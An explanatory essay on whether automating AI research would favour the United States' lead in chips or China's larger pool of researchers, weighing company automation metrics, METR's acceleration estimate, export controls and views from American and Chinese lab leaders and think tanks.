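# Chinese talent and American compute if AI research is automated

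## What automated AI research is and what it runs on

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers: writing code, running experiments, interpreting results and, eventually, choosing what to try next. It matters to the rivalry between the United States and China because China trains more scientists and engineers, while the United States and its allies control most of the chips used to build and run AI. If AI systems running on those chips can do researchers' work, China's advantage in people may be worth much less than it is today. How much less depends on what AI research needs besides researchers.

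### What goes into a better model

To build a better model, a laboratory needs people to find improvements, data to train on, electricity, and compute, meaning the processing capacity of AI chips. It uses training compute for the long training run that produces the finished model, and experiment compute for the many smaller runs that show researchers which ideas work. It also needs chips to run the finished model for customers and, increasingly, for its own staff.

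Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, accepts that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but argues that none of this counts "if the compute is insufficient". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, competes with those laboratories and wants tighter limits on their chips, so it has an interest in ranking compute above the other inputs. Still, it is right that people discover better training methods by running experiments, and that experiments use chips. A shortage of compute therefore limits both a laboratory's final training run and its search for improvements that would have reduced the compute needed for that run.

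### One idea, from proposal to large run

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses that list to sort the work of the company's own coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many steps. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's follow-up in November, estimates how often agents finish various kinds of task on their own.

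For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn more from the same text if it were trained on the easy documents first.

Somebody has to decide that this idea is worth trying ahead of fifty others. That takes almost no chips, but it does take a feel for what is likely to work, which people in the field call research taste. Agents do very little of this so far. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in August 2026. The researcher then designs a test that could prove the hunch wrong, with a definition of "easy", a model small enough to train with little compute, and a comparison model that gets the same documents in random order. This is mostly thinking too, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists experiment planning among the things agents still do badly.

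The next step is to write a program to sort the documents, change the training code, and create tests to compare the two models. Agents have taken on a lot of this work, but unevenly. TechRadar reports that they had a 43% success rate at building research infrastructure between August and October 2026, and OpenAI reports a 25% success rate for the code that runs finished models at scale.

Running the experiments requires chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A test model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it delivers 40% of that in practice,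 the test takes three and a half days. The researcher needs at least two such runs, and probably several of each kind, because results vary by chance. An effect in a small model can also vanish in a larger one, so the next test might use ten times the parameters and ten times the text. That would take a hundred times as many operations, or nearly a year on a single chip.

Somebody still has to launch these runs and watch them for faults. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed at launching runs in only 35% of cases, at monitoring them in 79%, at interpreting the results in 58%, and at reporting them to colleagues in 69%. If the improvement holds up, people decide whether to use it in the company's next large model, whose training can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks.

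A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest, as OpenAI points out, and for the same reason there is a limit to what one gains by speeding up a single step. The formula is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that goes faster and s is how much faster it goes. If coding is half the work and agents make it ten times faster, the whole goes only 1.8 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would no more than double the pace. Anthropic has already run into this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of all that code has become the constraint. OpenAI thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish, which is what one would expect if agents take over the thinking and typing but the test models still need their three and a half days.

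### Training, inference and the automated researcher

Training means adjusting a model's parameters using data. Many chips work on one model at once and keep exchanging results, so arithmetic speed and fast links between chips matter most. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. The model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from its memory. Each token takes only about two operations per parameter, so the chip often spends longer fetching numbers than multiplying them. In that case, memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processing units, matters more than arithmetic speed.

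Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Each chip's value is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of an H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could differ a good deal in how many copies of a model they can run.

An automated researcher is an AI system that does the work of an AI researcher or engineer. It reads code, proposes changes, writes programs and reads logs, all of which is inference by a model that has already been trained. The expensive training happens once. After that, a country could copy its automated researchers and would need only chips to run them.

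OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the price it charges customers for inference. By that measure, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly cautions that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

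Automated AI research needs chips for running experiments as well as for inference. A country with many chips for inference and few for experiments could run many automated researchers, but their experiments would have to wait for chips.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. It reports that the median answer was 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If the researchers value those two losses equally, they value one per cent of the team's compute somewhat more than one per cent of its people. This is weak evidence about the relative value of compute and researchers, because the trades were hypothetical and the survey covered only one well-supplied company.

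Chips can also be moved between projects faster than a specialist can be retrained. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%. By OpenAI's count, researchers offset about 85% of that fall by running more experiments on other models.

### How far automation has come

In September 2026 Anthropic published a set of indicators in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from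 a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where the AI does large pieces under close direction, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic derived these figures from internal work records such as Slack messages. Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its busiest internal platform at any one time.

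OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The label is generous, since OpenAI reports in the same document that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Progress has still been quick. OpenAI later estimated that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

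Handing research tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, used this figure and standard economic assumptions to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents the result as his own opinion and notes that colleagues disagree.

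Until the autumn, evidence suggested a more modest overall pace. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the system card, a technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. IFP, a Washington think tank, noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had found no recent acceleration as of August.

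METR has since revised that picture upwards. Its staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and employees and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express quotes this result in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that is right, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was.

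The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's worry that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. METR's result differs from the lower ones mostly because it includes unreleased models. On the public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue for a single jump in spring 2026 and an otherwise unchanged trend. A doubling at one company over one year is therefore plausible, but it may not last. METR has little confidence in its own finding that no shortage of algorithms, compute or data will stop further progress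 in the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, which would bear most directly on whether people or chips now limit the pace of progress.

Nearly all of these figures come from companies measuring themselves, with Anthropic rating its own work and OpenAI grading its own agents. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. In the November study, employees using the newest internal model estimated their productivity at around 12 times the unaided level, but METR gave that almost no weight. Public benchmarks are no substitute because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, they may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice. METR's study is the nearest thing to an outside check, but Anthropic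 removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Companies may also understate their progress. METR judged that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

People still make the most important decisions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Leaders of both companies have named 2028 as the year for full automation. In a simple METR forecast that IFP cites, more than 99% of AI research tasks are automated by 2032.

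### The export controls

Since October 2022 the US Department of Commerce has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its stated aim was to prevent the use of such chips in Chinese weapons programmes, military planning and human-rights abuses. American companies and officials now also defend the controls on broader grounds, and Anthropic credits them, together with American and allied engineering, for the American lead in compute. Washington has since changed the restrictions on particular chips, including Nvidia's H20 and H200. The controls apply to hardware whatever its use, so they limit both the chips a Chinese engineer uses to test ideas and the chips an automated researcher would run on.

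## The case that automation favours the side with more chips

Several American AI executives and analysts expect the export controls to matter more as automation advances. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, so it is at least possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

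### From more chips to better algorithms

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A country gets more automated researchers by adding chips, without having to educate anyone.
2. The side with more chips can therefore run more automated researchers, and it also has more experiment compute with which to test their ideas.
3. More tests turn up more improvements in training methods. Amodei calls these "compute multipliers". With a twofold multiplier, a company that used to pay $10 million to train a model of a given quality pays $5 million.
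4. The company puts the savings into a better model, and the better model does more of the next round of research.
5. Each round adds to the lead, so an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in algorithms too.

A simple formula shows the effect on China's lead in people. A country's total research workforce is

L = H + k × C

where H is the number of human researchers, C is the number of chips set aside for automated ones, and k is how many researchers' work one chip can do. Suppose that China has 2,000 human researchers and the United States 1,000, but that the United States has chips for 100,000 automated researchers and China for 10,000. The totals are 101,000 and 12,000. China's two-to-one lead in people has turned into a deficit of more than eight to one. These numbers are invented, though a tenfold American lead in chips is close to what several defenders of the argument assume.

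Anthropic describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Laboratories need compute to find these improvements, and a better method gets more out of every chip, so the laboratory with the most chips gains the most. If a method doubles efficiency, a laboratory with one chip gains the equivalent of one more, while a laboratory with ten gains the equivalent of ten more.

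But if both laboratories have the method, the ratio between them is still ten to one. The lead grows only if the leading side finds multipliers that the other side doesn't get. The argument's defenders disagree about how likely that is.

### Three replies about talent

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, doubts that either country can get far ahead on algorithms but still expects the United States to win. *Why America Wins* (2025) defends the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which China trails by three to six months through 2028, against the many readers who thought it underestimated China. The group agrees that China has amazing talent, better infrastructure and excellent companies, but argues that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a little more guarded in an interview for *6 Graphs That Show Where the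 U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), calling compute "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress".

The group thinks China, with 1.4 billion people, could not find enough algorithmic improvements to make up for its missing chips, partly because algorithmic secrets leak. A competitor can learn a lot by talking to a model, reading the published papers, or hiring away the people who built it. Governments could try to stop leaks by moving researchers to a military base and taking away their phones, but many would quit. The group therefore expects leaks to continue through 2027–28, which would make it hard for either country to gain a large lead from having better researchers.

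The group also thinks the United States is probably ahead on algorithms anyway. It was impressed by the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but Western models from about the same time probably gave more performance for their price. The group is less sure who has the better supply of talent, because China graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering but the United States recruits from the whole world.

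The group then assumes, for the sake of argument, that China has two to four times as much talent. In its model of automated research, a thousandfold larger pool of first-rate researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because there isn't enough compute to test all their ideas. A two- to fourfold advantage would therefore make little difference. The group adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, but this is weak support because that compute spending also covers final training runs and serving customers.

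If the group is right that compute limits talent this tightly, part of the wider argument is weaker. If a thousand times as many researchers would achieve so little, ten times as many automated researchers wouldn't achieve much on their own either. Most of the American advantage would have to come from running more experiments and training larger models.

Leaks also weaken the wider argument, because if they would stop China from turning better researchers into a lasting lead, they would also stop the United States from turning automated researchers into one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts this. It argues that most algorithmic advances soon reach the other country, so the American lead in models comes from compute. Anthropic wants the government to stop some of the leaks, starting with distillation, the training of one model on another's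 outputs.

### National totals and single projects

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, thinks people worry too much about whether China's best model matches America's. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with few chips can therefore gather enough for one good model, but it can't make many such models or try out many new ones. Heim describes AI systems as "virtual employees" and reasons that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can field proportionally more of them, in AI research as well as in logistics or drug discovery. By this reasoning, even if a Chinese laboratory matched the best American model, China would get much less work out of its own.

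Barath Harithas takes nearly the opposite view of the near term in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. He thinks national chip totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. In the long run, once a single model needs millions of chips, he too expects scale to decide the outcome.

Harithas's argument is stronger for automated research, at least if companies keep their discoveries to themselves, because OpenAI's chips don't test Google's ideas. The AI Futures Project accounts for this by assuming that China pools two-thirds of its chips in one national effort while American chips stay divided among competitors. This reduces the American lead from fivefold nationally to 1.5 to 2 times for the largest American project, which is why China is only a few months behind in the group's scenario. National totals would matter more if American companies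 learned quickly from one another, as the group says they do.

### Why the date matters

An intelligence explosion is a burst of progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial part of one in 2027–28, when Chinese chipmakers would still be catching up. If the explosion comes in the 2030s instead, the group agrees that "China will be in a strong position". By then China may be making large numbers of its own chips, and its plentiful energy would be a bigger advantage.

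How soon China becomes independent in chips depends partly on American policy. With mediocre enforcement of the export controls, the group thinks China may produce significant numbers of chips in the early 2030s, and it foresees a slight American lead in 2027 that almost disappears by 2030. Strict enforcement, extended to chipmaking equipment and components, could delay China's independence until the late 2030s, and in that case the group foresees a strong American lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond. Tarun Chhabra, who works for Anthropic, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that China already has the engineers, power and capital, so "it's just about the hardware, and it's for this window".

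*AI and the American Dream*, David Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, makes a case for the controls that doesn't depend on full automation. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, credits China with world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government able to mobilise both. He still thinks compute is likely to be decisive, because it limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments it can run and how widely it can deploy the result. He warns that the compute advantage will last only if American and allied policy preserves it.

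Feith also cites complaints from Chinese executives. The best known comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes him as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence that a shortage of chips holds back laboratories staffed by people, but it doesn't show whether the constraint gets tighter once AI does the research.

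### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic believes that automation favours the side with more chips. It argues that as models do more AI research, compute will lead to better algorithms more quickly, and that governments have only a short time to act. It estimates the current American lead at several months or more. If the United States and its allies tighten chip controls and curb distillation, Anthropic thinks "it may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

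Anthropic offers no calculation for that range. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, but says its account of the race comes mostly from personal conversations. IFP also credits the United States with about ten times China's compute, but puts the resulting lead at only about eight months.

In Anthropic's first scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in the controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match that year's American releases until 2029 or 2030. The few leading laboratories are all American, and Chinese companies win little business outside a narrow group of autocracies.

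In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Chinese laboratories have kept up by using chips abroad, distilling American models and using those models for their own AI research. China also adopts AI quickly at home, and sells cheap, slightly weaker models abroad from Huawei and Alibaba data centres. This is an exception to the chip argument, because a country with access to another country's models can use automated researchers without owning the chips they run on.

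The scenarios show what Anthropic hopes and fears, but they don't help much in judging whether its policies would work, because in both of them the outcome follows the policy. Anthropic doesn't include a scenario in which Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, or one in which Washington loosens them and the United States stays ahead.

Anthropic would also profit from the first scenario, in which it would be one of a few companies at the frontier and face little Chinese competition abroad. Tighter controls would cost it little, because it has few majority-Chinese-owned customers left to lose. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the company has refused to serve such firms, wherever they operate, since September 2025. That refusal must have cost it some revenue, which suggests that its concern about China isn't purely commercial.

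### A lead to spend on safety

Anthropic also argues that a close race would tempt companies and governments to skimp on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing ahead.

This is IFP's main reason for wanting a longer lead. Its policy proposals respond to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development. IFP worries that automated research could produce dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can build defences, and with fewer people watching. A longer lead would let American companies move compute from automated research to security and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) without falling behind. It would also give Washington more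 leverage in negotiations. IFP focuses on compute because governments can restrict access to chips for a long time, which is harder with algorithms or data.

IFP uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to show how little time an eight-month lead allows. It expects Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. When IFP made that estimate, the United States had about four months left to strengthen its defences.

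IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the American compute advantage from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold, which would add several months to the lead. Countering distillation might add about seven more months, and in the best case the lead could exceed two years. Several months is a modest gain from a compute advantage ten times as large. If compute produced algorithmic progress as readily as Anthropic suggests, one would expect a larger gain, at least once automation is well advanced. IFP also allows that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

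Using a lead for safety also conflicts with making it permanent. Every month that American companies spend on caution shortens the lead, and the compounding that Amodei described requires them to put their gains into the next model. IFP concedes that China could erase even a long lead by stealing a model. The AI Futures Project, which worries most about AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, would prefer an international agreement under which both countries stop racing.

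### What would have to be true

In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, said that the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. For automated research to give it that advantage, several things would have to be true:

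- The American lead in usable chips is large, even after counting the chips that China buys, smuggles, makes or rents. At least one American company also has more compute than a pooled Chinese project.
- AI can do nearly all of the research, including deciding what to try. As long as people have to supply the research taste, China's researchers keep much of their value.
- Talented people can't make up for a shortage of experiment compute by choosing better experiments or inventing more efficient methods.
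- Extra compute keeps producing improvements. If each new improvement takes many more experiments than the last, the loop could slow down before the lead has grown much.
- American discoveries and models stay out of Chinese hands long enough for American laboratories to build on them first.
- The most capable models matter more than how widely a country uses the models it has.
- All this happens before China can make enough good chips of its own.

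## The case that talent and efficiency can make up for scarce chips

The chip argument fails if good researchers can match others' results with far fewer chips. The strongest form of this view rests on four claims. Researchers who are short of chips learn to get more out of each one. Good judgement about which experiment to run matters most in a laboratory that can run only a few. A follower needs less compute than the leader because it already knows what works. Automation helps a laboratory that lacks staff or tools more than one that has plenty of both.

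Much of the support comes from people who run Chinese laboratories, although several of them also name chips as their biggest problem.

### Learning from scarcity

In January 2026, Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that "the rich waste GPUs" (AI chips) on training many things that prove useless. He said poor labs have to design their algorithms and computing systems to fit each other, which rich labs have little incentive to do. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates his remarks. At the same event, Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, described a training method that had doubled what his company's models learned from each token. A model of a given size then needs half as much text, and so half as much computation, to learn the same amount,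 which makes the method a twofold compute multiplier in Amodei's sense.

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek apparently thinks much the same. According to a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, he expects DeepSeek to keep a cost advantage because American laboratories don't have to economise and so "they don't develop the capability". The transcript leaked in July, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated parts of it. Liang has not confirmed that it is real. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly because the online reports frustrated him, but they could have done so whether the transcript was real or fake.

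A clear weakness of this argument is that rich laboratories can copy efficient methods. Chinese companies publish many of their methods and release their models openly, and an American company that adopts a method can use it on far more chips. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, points out that American laboratories also work on efficiency, though it is more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

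Even a method that everyone has could help a poorer laboratory more than a richer one. Lin said that serving customers uses the vast majority of his team's compute. Suppose a laboratory uses 80% of its chips for customers and 20% for experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to serve customers, they need only 40% of the chips, and the share left for experiments triples to 60%. In a richer laboratory that starts with an even split, the share for experiments would grow by only half, from 50% to 75%. These shares are invented, and the gain would disappear if lower costs attracted enough new customers to use the freed chips.

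### Choosing which experiment to run

Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, of which ten would work. A lab that can test all 100 will find all ten, however bad its judgement. A lab that can test only ten will find one on average if it picks at random, and all ten if it picks perfectly. Better judgement therefore can't help the first lab find more working ideas, but it can increase the number the second lab finds by up to ten times.

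If that is how research works, DeepSeek is well placed. The American AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, and writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that they all respected DeepSeek as the one with "the best research taste in execution". In the leaked transcript, Liang says exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, and compares it to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the company tries to limit assigned tasks to half of its employees' time and lets them spend the rest on their own projects, as long as compute is available.

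Researchers can also use less computing power for each test. Lin recalled that his team couldn't run every experiment on a model with seven billion parameters, so it used one with 1.8 billion. With the same training text, the smaller model needs about three-quarters less arithmetic, but the result may not hold in a larger model.

But the example with 100 ideas assumes that the rich laboratory runs out of things to test. If it has 1,000 ideas, it also has to choose, and better judgement helps it do so. The AI Futures Project believes that laboratories already have more good ideas than compute to test them, and automated researchers would add more.

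It is also uncertain whether judgement will remain a human advantage. When an investor asked whether taste would still matter once AI can improve itself, Liang reportedly answered that AI "doesn't lack taste and intuition today", only the ability to keep learning. His example was essay writing, which isn't much like choosing experiments, and OpenAI's agents still do very little high-level planning. But if he is right, the judgement that makes his researchers valuable could soon be available to anyone with enough chips.

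### Copying what works

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said at AGI-Next that once somebody has shown that something can be done, Chinese teams are confident of working it out "within a few months". Followers save compute by skipping the failed attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds and all use the same amount of compute, the leader runs ten attempts on average, while a follower that knows which one worked runs one. A follower that knows only that some method worked will save less, because it has to rediscover the details.

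Lambert calls Chinese laboratories "perfect fast-followers". He credits researchers' willingness to do unglamorous work, fewer fights over whose idea goes into the final model, and a large supply of students who pick up new methods quickly. Interconnected, a blog by someone on the same trip, describes interns who stay for a year or two and have full access to the compute. Both accounts rest on a short visit, which is limited evidence about a culture. One reader, who claimed to work at one of these laboratories, replied to Lambert that the rivalry between laboratories is real and that people may have hidden it from a visitor.

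A lab that copies a method still has to pay for the final training run. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to Liang, the largest models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while China's best use tens of billions. Liang said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model at the larger scale even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

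A follower also has to see what the leader is doing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned at AGI-Next that China's success with open models was misleading and that "our gap might still be widening", because American companies have many models they haven't released, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Automation could make this problem worse, since a company can use its best model for research long before outsiders see it. And if the leader doubles its pace, a follower six months behind is missing as much progress as a follower a year behind used to miss, unless automation speeds up copying too.

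The follower's advantage explains how China could stay close with few chips, but it is no reason to expect China to take the lead. Yao said China may still have too few people willing to take big risks on new approaches. In the leaked minutes, even DeepSeek aims only to cut its lag from 12–18 months to 3–6 months.

### What automation offers a poorer laboratory

Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek's next model should above all be useful to DeepSeek itself, so that the company can build the one after it faster. He also said that half of the company's core researchers are labelling data, because DeepSeek can't afford to buy as much high-quality annotation as American companies do. If AI could do that labelling, DeepSeek would have twice as many core researchers for everything else. A company that already pays outsiders to label its data would free up fewer researchers.

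Chinese laboratories also told Lambert that the data they could buy was often poor, so their researchers spent a lot of time building training tasks themselves. Laboratories that use Huawei's chips have to adapt software written for Nvidia's, and AI might take over that work too.

Some of this help comes from American models. Lambert says all the researchers he talked to mentioned building with Claude, although it is nominally banned in China. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes technicians who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build their own models. A lab without access to these models has to run its automated researchers on chips it could have used for customers or experiments.

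This claim is hard to reconcile with the claim that China has abundant talent. A laboratory full of capable students gains less from automated labour than one that struggles to hire. If automation frees those students for research, they will need more chips for their experiments. The argument is strongest for chores like labelling, which take up the time of a laboratory's most experienced people.

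### Huang's argument and home-made chips

The best-known American advocate of this view is Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in 2026, according to Investing News Network's *NVIDIA Announces CEO Transition*. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure that gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster (Republic World, 2025). That October he said that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and that it is a mistake not to have them build on American technology (Fortune, 2025). In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, he calls the number of these researchers one of China's "national treasures".

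Huang had a large commercial interest in lifting the controls. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Nvidia had written down $5.5 billion of inventory after the US government began requiring licences for the company's sales to China. Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 95% before the controls, 50% that spring and zero by October.

His argument also requires that chips matter enough for China to want them, but not so much that the United States can't safely sell them. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that China already has enough compute, a claim the economics blog Noahpinion called "not coherent".

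Chan, who doesn't sell chips, makes a more careful case. He thinks the controls slow China down now but may speed up its chipmaking in the longer run, because they pushed the government and companies to build a supply chain without American technology. If so, chips may become less scarce in China, but that is different from researchers learning to do without them. Chan also attributes China's small lag to efficiency, smuggled chips, compute abroad and distillation, so we can't judge from the lag alone how much efficiency has achieved.

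### What Chinese executives say about chips

"The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," Liang reportedly said in the leaked minutes, adding that all the differences in talent, models and applications come down to compute. If so, scarcity would hold researchers back rather than help them, because those with more chips would run more experiments and learn more from them. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) treats compute as the only thing keeping China's best laboratories from catching up.

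But Liang was talking to investors, so he had a reason to present his company's weaknesses as problems money could fix. He also wasn't entirely consistent, since elsewhere in the transcript he says that better data annotation depends mostly on time rather than money or chips.

Lin's remarks are more reliable because he made them in public. He said that American compute may be ten to a hundred times China's, and that American companies use a huge amount of it for next-generation research. He put the chance that a Chinese company will lead AI in three to five years at 20%, which he called very optimistic. Yao thought the chance was "quite high", but named chip production and software as the main bottlenecks. Lambert found that everyone he visited wanted more Nvidia chips.

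### The scarcest input

ARI's *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". The group thinks China may have the advantage in energy, data and talent, and wants the United States to lead in those as well as in compute. As a formula, its rule is

output = min(compute, energy, data, talent)

with each input measured by how much AI development it could support. If China's compute supports ten units and its talent forty, its output is ten, and another million engineers would leave it at ten. Taken literally, the rule means that talent can't make up for scarce chips at all. ARI's own example is DeepSeek, which reportedly couldn't release a model called R2 because it lacked the compute to serve it widely.

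The same rule can also work against the United States. If American chips could support 100 units of output but American power stations only 60, some of the chips would sit idle. Automation would make talent less of a constraint in both countries, but it would raise output only where talent was the scarcest input.

The rule is too strict, though, because compute multipliers let talent make up for some of the missing chips.

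### Replacing chips or getting more from them

Showing that talent raises the return on compute is easier than showing that it replaces compute. In a simple model, output is e × C, where C is the number of chips and e is how much researchers get out of each one. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips and twice its efficiency produces a fifth as much. It would need ten times the efficiency to match its rival, and more if the rival's lead in chips grew.

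DeepSeek claims to get comparable results with about a twentieth of the compute that the leading American companies use. This is only partial evidence that talent can replace compute, because DeepSeek also estimates that it is 12 to 18 months behind, and it uses less compute partly because it waits until others have found out what works.

Talent raises the return on compute if Chinese researchers choose better experiments or waste fewer chips than others would in their place. Lin's and Lambert's accounts make that plausible. From Washington's point of view, a higher return would also be a good argument for the export controls, because a talented laboratory loses more research than a less talented one for each chip withheld.

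For talent to replace compute, Chinese laboratories would have to keep finding efficiencies that American laboratories don't copy, as fast as the gap in chips grows. Their researchers' judgement would have to stay better than that of AI systems running on American chips. Laboratories that rely on following American companies would need those companies to keep revealing what works. And it would have to remain possible to build the best models without enough chips for the largest training runs.

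## The case that the outcome depends on a slower contest

The arguments about chips and talent both assume that software research decides who leads in AI. A third view is that software research won't decide this alone, or won't decide it soon enough for today's chip lead to matter. On this view, advanced AI also requires robots, factories and many more chips, which take years to build. That would give China time to use its manufacturing industry and make better chips of its own.

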